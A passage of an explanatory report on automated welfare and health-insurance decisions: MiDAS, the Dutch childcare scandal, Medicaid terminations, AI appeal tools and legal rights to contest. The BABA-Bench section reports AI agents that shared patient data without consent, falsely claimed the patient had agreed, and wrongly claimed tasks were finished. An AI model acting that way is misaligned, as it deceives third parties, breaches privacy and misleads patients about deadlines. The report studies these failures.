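The penalty could reach four times the disputed amount. A person whom MiDAS flagged for wrongly receiving $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 plus interest, which the state could take from her wages and tax refunds. The press reported in late 2016 that the agency's penalty fund had grown from about $3 million to about $155 million in a few years.

The agency eventually re-examined 22,427 of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and found that about 93% were wrong. Unlike a reversal rate, that figure includes cases that nobody had appealed. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. A wider review found that 44% of the fraud findings involving staff were also wrong. Human involvement helped, but staff were working from the same faulty leads.

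In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to a fair process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, and a judge approved it in January 2024.

Neither court decided whether officials had wanted money from people who never saw the questionnaire. The ten-day rule is stronger evidence of that intent than anything in Robodebt's design, because someone had to decide to treat no answer as fraud, and the penalties went to the agency's own fund. But officials could also have adopted the rule because they assumed that honest people would reply. Either way, the agency accepted the income while the fund grew.

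### The Netherlands: full repayment and stalled objections

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved less automation than Robodebt or MiDAS, but much harsher rules. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents must pay part of the cost themselves. From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its staff should check. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection regulator later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

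Staff set the debt, not the score, and they did so under an all-or-nothing reading of the law. Suppose a parent received €10,000 in allowance, owed €1,000 as her own share and could prove that she had paid only €900. A proportionate rule would have cost her close to the missing €100. Under the authority's reading, she had to repay all €10,000. If officials also labelled her conduct as intentional or grossly negligent, she could not get an affordable payment plan.

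Objecting did little good. In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman reported on 232 families who used one childminding agency and whose allowances the authority had stopped. Many had waited far beyond the legal deadline for an answer to their objections, and meanwhile had to pay for childcare themselves or give up work. Parents who reached a judge usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

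The Dutch case is almost the reverse of Australia's, where people could win at the tribunal without changing anything for anyone else. In the Netherlands, the courts were applying the same harsh rule as the authority, so a low reversal rate would have wrongly suggested that the authority was mostly right. Carney, citing research by Maarten Bouwmeester, lists complicated routes to redress and a lack of legal aid among the reasons safeguards against automated welfare decisions fail internationally.

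The Dutch parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. The report described intense political pressure to fight fraud after a 2013 scandal over a gang that had claimed benefits for people who did not live in the country. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the anti-fraud work was also supposed to recover enough money to pay for itself, which rewarded large recoveries. Officials therefore did seek money from enforcement, but the evidence that they wanted objections to stall is weaker. A backlog that they only tolerated would have had the same effect on the families.

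### Medicaid: losing coverage over a form

Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. States run it and share the cost with the federal government. They must regularly check that members still qualify. In a procedural termination, a state ends someone's coverage because it lacks a form or an answer, without having found that they no longer qualify.

States carried out few Medicaid eligibility checks during the pandemic, when Congress paid them extra to keep people enrolled. The checks resumed in spring 2023. By September 2024, according to KFF's count, more than 25 million people had lost coverage, about 69% of them for procedural reasons. Some of these people had found other insurance and had no reason to return the form, so not all of the procedural cut-offs were mistakes. But in a KFF survey in early 2024, 47% of the adults who had lost Medicaid were back on it and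 23% were uninsured.

In 2023 federal officials found that systems in about 30 states were checking eligibility for the household as a unit. Children can qualify for coverage at higher family incomes than their parents, so a state should check each person separately before asking for paperwork. Because of the error, a child who clearly qualified could lose coverage when a parent hadn't returned a form. The states restored coverage to nearly 500,000 people, most of whom had not appealed. That response suggests the error was accidental, since a government counting on the savings could have waited for each family to complain.

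#### The checks due in January 2027

A federal law passed in July 2025 adds a new reason people can lose Medicaid coverage. Most adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of the program will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study, training or volunteering, unless they are exempt. States must start requiring this by 1 January 2027, though the health secretary can give them more time.

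The law requires states to search available data, such as payroll records, before asking people for proof. If they find none, they send a notice, and the person has 30 days to show that she complied or is exempt. Good data would spare many people the paperwork, but someone who cleans houses for cash, or whose employer reports wages late, will have to answer the notice. Earnings of $580 a month also count as compliance, and seasonal workers may average theirs over six months. Averaging helps the claimant here, because one month without earnings needn't end her coverage.

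Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped it. In a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found no increase in employment and estimated that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. If so, most of those who lost coverage probably were working but failed to report it. Arkansas at first accepted reports only through a website, and the current law's data searches should improve on that.

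Supporters of the requirement say that adults who can work should do so, and that Medicaid should concentrate on people who can't. But Congress also sought savings that depend on people losing coverage. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, projected that the requirement would save the federal government $326 billion over ten years and leave 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034. Some of the savings would come from people who don't meet the requirement, so the estimate doesn't show that Congress wanted eligible people to lose coverage.

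The states that send the notices have less to gain. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of covering this group, so a state's share of the savings (r in the formula for the payer's gain) is about 10%, and the state must also help pay for the checks.

#### Who builds the systems

States rely heavily on contractors for this software. The consulting firm Deloitte has built or run eligibility systems in about half the states. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had unlawfully ended people's Medicaid coverage, partly because of faults in a system Deloitte built. Georgia already has a work requirement for a small Medicaid programme. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that the state had spent about $54 million on running the programme, much of it on technology, and about $26 million on medical care.

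These contracts generally pay for building and maintaining software, so a vendor, unlike the reviewers in Medicare's WISeR pilot, earns nothing extra when someone loses coverage. It may also lose little when the software is wrong. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes agencies that spent millions on automated systems and then millions more fixing the problems those systems caused. If the original vendor wins the repair contract, it can earn money by fixing its own mistakes.

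In Calo and Citron's main example, Arkansas, hoping to save money, replaced nurses' assessments in 2016 with an algorithm that set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid. The algorithm cut one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked, and its designers and vendors could not or would not explain it. Calo and Citron think that wrong rules get into benefits software more often through mistakes or inattention than through malice. Most of the evidence here fits that view, but an agency that can't explain its software can't tell which of its savings came from mistakes.

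The 2025 law contains one safeguard against conflicts of interest. A state may not let a contractor with financial ties to Medicaid's private insurers decide who has met the work requirement. Those insurers are paid monthly for each member, so they lose money when the state wrongly removes someone. The safeguard excludes companies with a reason to keep people enrolled, but it wouldn't stop a state from offering another contractor a share of the savings.

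## AI tools that write appeals for claimants

Ellen Prather's appeal took her eleven hours, and a language model could have done some of that work in minutes. Doctors were among the first to use one for appeals. The American Hospital Association's *Will a Chatbot Be Just What the Doctor Ordered for Reimbursement Appeals?* (2023) describes a video by a Florida rheumatologist, Clifford Stermer, showing how to write an appeal letter with ChatGPT. The video, posted in November 2022, had more than 143,000 views by early January. Several organisations now offer patients tools for writing appeals. These tools make appeals much easier to write, but there is little independent evidence that they make appeals more likely to succeed, and insurers can respond in ways that keep wrong denials profitable.

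### From denial letter to filed appeal

If Prather had used one of these tools, she would have started by scanning her denial letter for software to convert to text. Fight Health Insurance, a free tool by the software engineer Holden Karau, also removes the patient's name and address at this stage, according to Healthcare Economist's *AI Health Insurance Technology* (2024). She could then have uploaded her policy and added her own account of what happened.

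Next, the software looks for arguments against the insurer's stated reason. HealthWell Foundation's *When Insurance Companies Say “No”* (2026) describes how Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina, searches the policy, medical literature, clinical guidelines and the rules on appeals, then takes under two minutes to draft a letter that the patient can edit. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that demands an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI scan. If a California regulator has already overturned such a demand, the software can also reuse the regulator's reasoning.

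The tools differ in how much of the filing they handle. Counterforce's users send the letter themselves, though a case manager can help them revise it and take the case to independent review. Claimable, a company founded in 2023, sends the letter to the insurer's appeals department and sometimes to executives, politicians and journalists as well, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. Its version for hospitals and drug companies also tracks each case. Someone using a general chatbot has to find the right documents, check the draft, send it and remember the deadline.

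Prather might have done better to request her claim file before filing her first appeal. The file holds the records her insurer used to make the decision, and it could have shown her what evidence the insurer lacked. ProPublica's *Claim File Helper* writes the request for free, and the insurer should answer within 30 days.

### Who pays

Karau spent about $10,000 building Fight Health Insurance, according to BGR, and charges only an optional $5 for faxing. Counterforce is free to patients because the National Institutes of Health and the University of Pennsylvania fund it. The basic versions of general chatbots are free too. Claimable charges patients $40 to $50 per appeal, but one of its early investors told Bloomberg that selling to individual patients doesn't work at scale.

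Claimable therefore turned to drug manufacturers, and had signed deals with four by April 2026. A denied claim for a branded drug is lost revenue for its maker. If a drug costs $1,000 a month and a patient would take it for a year, winning an appeal brings in up to $12,000, so the manufacturer could sensibly pay $100 for an appeal with a 5% chance of success.

The manufacturer's interests and the patient's often coincide. Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026) describes Bryan Kopsick, a golf caddie who had taken Remicade for Crohn's disease since he was 12. In January 2026 his new insurer, UnitedHealthcare, wanted him to try cheaper alternatives, although he had 18 years of evidence that Remicade worked for him. A patient just starting treatment may have no good reason to refuse the cheaper drug, but the manufacturer earns as much from that patient's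 prescription as from Kopsick's.

Manufacturers also have no reason to pay for appeals over most other kinds of care. Charities, public grants or the patients themselves would have to pay for appeals over Prather's MRI scan and the $140 blood test.

### Success rates from the companies themselves

About three in four of Claimable's roughly 4,000 users had their denials reversed, according to Awesome Capital's summary of Bloomberg's reporting (2026). A Claimable press release (2026) gives a rate above 80% for "established conditions". *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (GrepBeat, 2025) gives a success rate of over 50% for Counterforce, compared with 40% for appeals in general, while a blog by Counterforce's sister company, CareYaya, gives more than 70%. All these figures come from the organisations themselves. Fight Health Insurance had more than 1,000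 users by December 2024 but did not know how many had won.

None of the figures compares similar patients with and without the tool. Medicare Advantage insurers already reverse about 81% of appealed denials and marketplace insurers about 34%, so a 75% success rate could be impressive or disappointing, depending on who the users are. Claimable also handles only 28 conditions and 90 treatments it has prepared for, which should raise its success rate.

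An appeal may succeed for reasons other than the letter. In one case, Claimable contacted the patient's senator and governor, the insurer's chief executive, and Mark Cuban, a billionaire investor in Claimable. Cuban emailed the head of the patient's employer and posted about the case on LinkedIn, and the insurer reversed its denial within a day. This approach is unlikely to work for thousands of patients at once. Researchers could test a tool fairly by offering it to a random half of people with new denials and comparing how many in each half eventually got paid.

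### Independent tests of the letters

Researchers have tested how well AI tools write appeals more carefully than whether those appeals succeed. McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026), in *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, had four models write appeals for one simulated radiology patient. Four radiologists, who didn't know which model had written which letter, thought most of the letters would make useful templates. But the radiologists agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so their ratings are weak evidence. ChatGPT-4o invented 29% of its references, and the other three models invented 80% of theirs.

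Those models date from 2024, and a newer one did better. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 to write 29 letters requesting kidney drugs. It cited valid sources in 27 of them and reasoned well in nearly all. Six letters had the wrong diagnosis code, usually because the model had misjudged the stage of the patient's kidney disease. A wrong code can get a claim denied when a program like Cigna's PxDx decides which claims to pay by matching codes.

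Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, found a similar mix of strong clinical content and incomplete paperwork. They had three models write 135 letters for invented patients without telling the models the insurers' criteria. They detected no invented clinical facts, but the letters often left out billing codes and the length of approval requested. The near-perfect clinical scores deserve some caution because all 62 corrections from their manual check raised a score.

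Both of these studies tested prior authorization requests, not appeals, and none of the three measured how insurers responded. Language models also still invent references in harder fields. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that, of 300 references on neurological intensive care generated by GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, 28% did not exist. Claimable tries to prevent this by restricting its software to a library of studies, laws and policies that its staff have selected. A patient using a general chatbot has to look up each reference herself, or risk giving the insurer a reason to distrust an otherwise valid appeal.

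#### Software that handles the whole case

Besides writing appeal letters, newer AI agents can contact clinics, complete forms and chase replies. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulations based on real patient-advocacy cases, such as finding out which insurer should pay for a walker. The three researchers work with Baba, a start-up in this field. Claude Opus 5 achieved everything the patient needed in 81.6% of its attempts, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5% of attempts.

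The most common breach was sharing a patient's information without consent. In one simulation, a man who wanted a mobility scooter let the agent contact his primary care office. The agent then gave his details to a wheelchair clinic and falsely told it that he had agreed. Agents were also wrong 32% of the time when they clearly claimed to have finished. A patient who believed such a claim could miss her deadline.

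The test had no human baseline, so it can't show whether a human advocate would have done better. It does suggest that agents are more reliable when they are given the correct steps. When the researchers did this with two weaker models, both followed the steps more than 90% of the time without breaking a rule. An agent that handles a few well-understood kinds of denial may therefore be much safer than one that has to work out each case from scratch.

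### People the tools don't reach

A drafting tool can't help someone who never opens the denial letter. In the earlier example of 10,000 wrongly denied claims, only 6,000 people understood the letter and found out that they could appeal. If a tool got all 6,000 to file, and nothing else changed, the insurer would pay 3,375 claims instead of 1,620 and still keep the money for the other 6,625.

Somebody has to contact the rest. Drug companies' support programmes can do this because they often learn that an insurer has refused a prescription. Claimable says more than 70% of the patients these programmes refer to it submit an appeal. Counterforce takes a van with a satellite connection, a scanner and a fax machine to churches and community centres in rural North Carolina. Both approaches cost far more per patient than a website does.

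Other obstacles lie outside the patient's control. Software could have explained to Prather why her treatment notes mattered, but only the clinic could supply them. A doctor may also have to sign a letter confirming that the treatment is necessary. In Health Care Uncovered's *How AI Helped a Woman Overcome Health Insurance Company Gridlock*, an advocate at an arthritis practice says that winning one case takes an expert 10 to 25 hours, including talking to patients and their employers. Most of that work remains even when software cuts the writing to two minutes.

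### Whether people are appealing more

The available figures don't show a surge of appeals from patients. In Medicare Advantage, the number of appeals rose by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024, to roughly 470,000, but only because insurers issued more denials. The appeal rate hardly changed. These figures end just as the specialised tools were appearing, and Claimable's 4,000 users would barely have changed them.

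Surveys by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, are more recent but harder to compare. In 2023, more than half of the insured working-age adults who had been denied coverage said that neither they nor their doctor had challenged the denial. According to Unell, results published in June 2026 showed that about half of privately insured people with a denial in the family had appealed. That could be a small increase in appeals, or it could reflect differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked.

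In Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun*, Fawad Butt, a former chief data officer at UnitedHealthcare, says insurers face a "deluge of appeals" from hospitals and clinics whose software "keeps appealing everything". Butt gave no numbers, and he has a financial interest in this claim because he co-founded a company that sells AI to both sides.

### How insurers might respond

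If a tool cut Prather's work from eleven hours to two and charged her $50, contesting a denial would cost her about $104 instead of $300. With an 80% chance of winning, she would appeal any bill above $130, including the $140 blood test.

If people contested half of the wrong denials of that test instead of 12%, the insurer's average gain from a wrong denial would fall from $110 to $29. This uses the earlier figures of $5 to issue a denial and $100 to handle an appeal. If people contested more than about 64%, the insurer would lose money on wrong denials and would do better to pay the claims in the first place.

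But an insurer can also change how it handles appeals. The table compares some options under the same assumption that people contest half of the wrong denials.

| What the insurer does with appeals over a $140 test | Average gain per wrong denial |
|---|---|
| Staff review each appeal for $100 and reverse 80% | $29 |
| The same, but staff demand another document, and 30% of those who would have won never send it | $46 |
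| It concedes every appeal, at a cost of $5 each | $63 |
| Software reviews each appeal for $5 and reverses 80% | $77 |
| Software reviews each appeal for $5 and reverses 50% | $98 |

Conceding an appeal is cheaper for the insurer here than reviewing it carefully, because a review would cost $100 and save an average of $28. The insurer still keeps the money of everyone who doesn't appeal.

Automating the insurer's review of appeals makes the biggest difference. If software handles each appeal for $5 and reverses the same 80%, the insurer still gains $18 from each wrong denial when everybody appeals. Appeals that are easy to file put pressure on an insurer mainly by taking up its staff's time, and software removes much of that pressure. Independent review limits how many good appeals the insurer can reject, but only if people request it after being rejected, and in the marketplace plans about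 4% do.

There is little evidence yet about which of these responses insurers are choosing. Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, said in July 2025 that the company was adding AI to its payment checks as hospitals added it to their billing. In a survey of 93 insurers that year, nine said they used or were considering AI to deny prior authorization requests. Neither example shows an insurer using software to reject appeals.

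#### Longer queues

An insurer that keeps human reviewers may fall behind. If its staff can decide 1,000 appeals a week and 1,200 arrive, 2,000 patients will be waiting after ten weeks, and a new appeal, however strong, will take two weeks longer than it would have at the start.

Some of the extra appeals will be weak, because even someone with a 10% chance of recovering $1,000 might spend two hours with a free tool. If the effort of appealing deters weak cases, making appeals easier reduces that benefit. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of laws, policies and medical guidance for training software, proposes using models to predict which appeals deserve to succeed under the rules, so that regulators and administrators can handle those sooner. The same predictions could help regulators check insurers' decisions.

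### An arms race or a fairer fight

Mello and colleagues write that insurers and health care providers are adopting AI so quickly that people have likened it to an arms race. Insurers buy software that checks requests against their criteria and drafts replies, while providers buy software that gathers records, completes forms and picks out the denials most likely to be overturned. Mello and colleagues think these tools could correct many wrongful denials but could also entrench them.

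Their main worry about appeals is that software learns which appeals succeed from the insurer's past decisions. Suppose an insurer has been reversing 60% of its denials of back scans on appeal, so clinics' software recommends contesting them. If the insurer starts rejecting nearly all of these appeals, whatever their merits, the software will learn that they fail and recommend fewer. The insurer can then deny back scans with little opposition.

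Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, expects insurers to win an AI race with patients. She told PBS News Hour in *How patients are using AI to fight denied insurance claims* (2025) that insurers will "up the ante" as patients' tools improve, and that patients and providers don't have insurers' resources. She also fears that insurers will use AI to find patients with expensive care who won't appeal or won't live long enough to finish an appeal, though she cited no insurer that does so.

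Warris Bokhari, Claimable's chief executive, argues that insurers have automated denials while patients still fight them one at a time, and that cheap appeals "restore that balance of power". He has a financial interest in this argument, but the imbalance is real, and a tool that reduces it helps most with the small claims that people now abandon.

Bokhari's case is stronger if the tools do more than win individual appeals. Counterforce copies state regulators on its letters to alert them to patterns of denials, and Claimable is considering class-action lawsuits when it finds wrongful denials across many patients. Either could cost an insurer more than the disputed claims. Some vendors are trying to prevent disputes by selling shared systems that let insurers and providers exchange records and apply the same criteria. Oliva would rather have regulators check that insurers' tools make accurate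 decisions, so that fewer patients need to appeal.

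## Rights to notice, reasons and human review

Software that drafts appeals can only use the process that the law and the payer provide. To contest a denial in practice, a person needs a notice stating the reason and the rule behind it, access to the evidence, a reviewer with the authority and time to change the decision, a known standard for success, and a remedy if the challenge succeeds. European and American laws now require some of these when software helps make a decision, but many of these rights help only people who start a challenge.

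### Where a challenge can break down

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sorts failed challenges to automated decisions into five types. The platform and credit bureau examples below are Stewart's, and the others come from cases described earlier.

| Type of failure | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A reason | Arkansas officials couldn't explain how their software set a disabled man's hours of care |
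| Explanation without evidence | A way to check the reason | A nursing home patient learns how long "similar patients" stay but can't see the data |
| Evidence without a forum | Somewhere to take it | A patient in Medicare's WISeR pilot can't appeal unless her doctor performs the procedure and bills for it |
| Forum without standards | A known test for success | A social media platform's reviewers decide appeals without published standards or precedents |
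| Standards without remedies | A correction | A credit bureau admits an error but doesn't update the record |

None of the five covers a process that works for anyone who completes it but that most people never start. Ellen Prather was given a reason, had somewhere to contest the decision, and eventually got her money. If the eleven hours of work had put her off, her case wouldn't fit anywhere in the table.

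The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest automated decisions, modelled on due process. They distinguish rights that set out precise steps from rights that state only a general standard. Precise steps are easier for someone without a lawyer to use. Prather, for example, could rely on fixed deadlines, but her insurer would have designed the process if she had only had a general right to contest.

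Kars Alfrink and colleagues' framework applies earlier, when the software is designed. It lists five features of a contestable system and six development practices, according to a summary by Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. The features include human review on request and built-in safeguards, which don't depend on a complaint. In Prather's case, a safeguard might have required a check with her clinic about the missing physiotherapy record instead of letting it count as proof that she had never gone.

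### Reasons that people can use

Yurrita and her co-authors interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes. Each read an invented letter accusing them of illegal holiday letting, based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not used. An information sheet then listed the factors behind the accusation, such as "Street code +3.87" and "Floor surface area +0.63".

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the scores didn't explain this. "Don't give me these numbers," one participant said. They wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken and what evidence the city had. Participants thought a false accusation of renting out a home would be the hardest to answer, because they would have to prove they had never done it. Daniel Reid, the invented Robodebt claimant, had the same difficulty with earnings he never received.

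Most participants preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party who understood both law and data. Some thought they could feasibly challenge the system itself only as a group. They agreed that correcting the software's mistakes wasn't their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

The accusation was hypothetical, and 13 of the 21 participants had a background in computer science, engineering or law. People who are ill or short of money would probably need more help than they did. Most patients are unlikely to be able to use a list of weighted factors if these participants couldn't.

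A useful reason can save the person contesting a decision a lot of work. Suppose Prather's letter had said that the insurer had no record of six weeks of physiotherapy and needed the clinic's treatment notes. If that had cut her work from eleven hours to four, contesting would have cost her about $108. With an 80% chance of winning, she would have appealed any bill above $135, instead of only those above $375.

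### Access to the evidence

Stewart argues that a good explanation is of little use to someone who can't check it. The evidence comes from 168 legal cases about automated decisions between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had reached an outcome. People who obtained at least some evidence about how the system had treated them won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won one of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference, and all four people who got a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

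This is weak evidence that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong. Stewart was also the only person coding the cases. In borderline cases, Stewart coded a specific, testable claim as partial access and a general claim as no access, so strong cases were more likely to count as having evidence. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups accounted for 85 of the resolved cases and obtained evidence in all of them. We can learn little from their record about how a patient would fare with her claim file.

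Evidence doesn't help if the law bars the claim. Six of the eight people or groups who had evidence and lost were suing online platforms, which Section 230, a US law, shields from many claims over what users post.

#### Testing the decision

Stewart proposes a right called counterfactual interrogation, which would let people test the software that made a decision against them. They would have 30 days after the decision to request access to a copy of the system. They could then change their details up to 50 times and see whether the result changed, without seeing the program's internal workings. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference.

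If Prather had been able to test the software, he or she could have entered six weeks of physiotherapy, seen the denial change to an approval, and known which document to send. A nursing home patient could check whether living alone shortened her forecast stay. But an organisation might program its software to behave better during tests, as carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and compulsory logs to prevent this.

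Running dozens of tests also adds work for someone already struggling with a form. The tests would probably be more useful to advocates and appeal-writing software, which handle the same kind of denial repeatedly, than to a patient contesting her first denial.

### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only in limited circumstances, such as when a contract requires it or the person affected has given explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't specify how thorough the human review must be or what the person must show to get the decision changed.

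An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a European vendor if an insurer's staff nearly always followed its forecasts, although the court hasn't decided such a case.

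In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU explained what people can find out about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of which personal data was used and how, clear enough to let them challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help.

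That last kind of explanation could be the most useful to a claimant, since "with proof of six weeks' physiotherapy, we would have paid" is almost a set of instructions. But the organisation chooses which changes to mention, which is why Stewart wants people to run their own tests. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The company therefore can't refuse just by citing trade secrets, but this review can add another stage to the dispute. The Austrian customer had already won in a national court and still needed a ruling from the EU's highest court, over a contract worth €120 a year. The ruling helps later claimants, but few people would have pursued it just for themselves.

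The European Commission has proposed amendments to Article 22 that, according to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026), would stop it from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until they agree.

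#### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR misses because a human made the final choice. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a person can request an explanation of a seriously harmful decision based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

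The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so it could cover a scheme like Robodebt. For private health insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims. A European patient in Prather's position might therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Even where the right in Article 86 of the AI Act applies, it isn't clear when people can start using it. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in areas such as benefits and credit to 2 December 2027, but it didn't postpone Article 86. The law firm Steptoe notes that dates the amendment doesn't address stay the same, so the right appears to apply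 already, even though the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not.

The postponed rules include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Someone could therefore have a right to an explanation but no way of knowing that software was involved. Operators of systems in use before the new date are also largely exempt unless the design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. An organisation could avoid some obligations for years by keeping an old system.

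### American rules on AI in claims review

American law has no equivalent of Article 22 that covers every kind of automated decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurance. It requires a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity, and software used in the review can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. Insurers must also check their tools periodically for accuracy (KFF, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, 2026).

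By April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights, citing KFF. Their requirements differ:

- Arizona's HB 2175 requires a health care provider to review a claim or request independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).
- Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to issue a denial based on medical necessity.
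- Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to patients, doctors, the state insurance department and the public.
- Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a reviewer's automated system at any time.

These laws mostly regulate how insurers deny claims, and a patient whose claim is denied still has to complete the same forms. Human review could spare her the forms by preventing the denial. Disclosure is less helpful. Learning that software had rejected her claim would have saved Prather little time, because she needed to know about the six-week rule.

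The laws also leave out many denials. KFF notes that almost all of the laws concern decisions about medical necessity and don't necessarily cover administrative ones, such as whether the plan excludes a treatment. In a market like HealthCare.gov's, a human-review rule limited to medical necessity decisions would reach only about one denial in twenty.

Many workers aren't covered by state insurance rules. Most people with insurance through an employer are in self-funded plans, and a federal law called ERISA generally exempts private employers' self-funded plans from those rules. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but regulators haven't said what that means when software does part of the review. The Labor Department sued one large plan administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. The settlement created a fund for people whose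 claims the administrator had improperly denied.

Medicare Advantage insurers must consider each patient's circumstances and have a health care professional review every medical necessity denial. Medicaid rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make the decision when a private plan refuses a service, but they don't mention AI. Under these protections, the patient doesn't have to request a review before the denial. However, she can't easily tell whether the professional considered her circumstances or just accepted the software's answer.

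#### Attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. KFF explains that the administration's proposal would still let states enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. Whether SB 1120 survives could then depend on whether courts treat it as a law about AI or about insurance. A state could make its law less likely to be overridden by requiring a clinician to decide every medical necessity denial, whatever software the insurer uses.

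A December 2025 executive order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that executive orders can't override state laws in this way, but that the threat of litigation still pressures states. Republicans in Congress tried and failed in 2025 to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. As of May 2026, Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

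### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Human review can help by making denials more expensive to issue and by giving a reviewer the chance to notice that one is wrong. Both effects depend on how long the reviewer spends on each case, and none of the state requirements that KFF describes sets a minimum time.

Suppose, as before, that 12% of people appeal, 80% of them win and each appeal costs the insurer $100 to handle. If a doctor earning $200 an hour spends twelve minutes on each file, roughly what an Elevance reviewer described, the insurer still profits from wrongly denying any claim above about $58. Most hospital bills are far above that, so the expense of review wouldn't deter an insurer from denying them, and review would help only if the doctor caught the error.

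Doctors can find it hard to disagree with software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%.

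People don't always defer to algorithms, though. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied child welfare staff in Pennsylvania while a fault made their software display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong. They also had information of their own, including what callers had told them. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people, including civil servants, were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

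Reviewers' access to information beyond the software's output may explain part of the difference. An insurer's doctor who reads the medical notes can find a reason to disagree with the software, but its summary alone provides little basis for doing so. Michigan's unemployment staff had the same faulty leads as the software, and nearly half of the fraud findings they were involved in were wrong.

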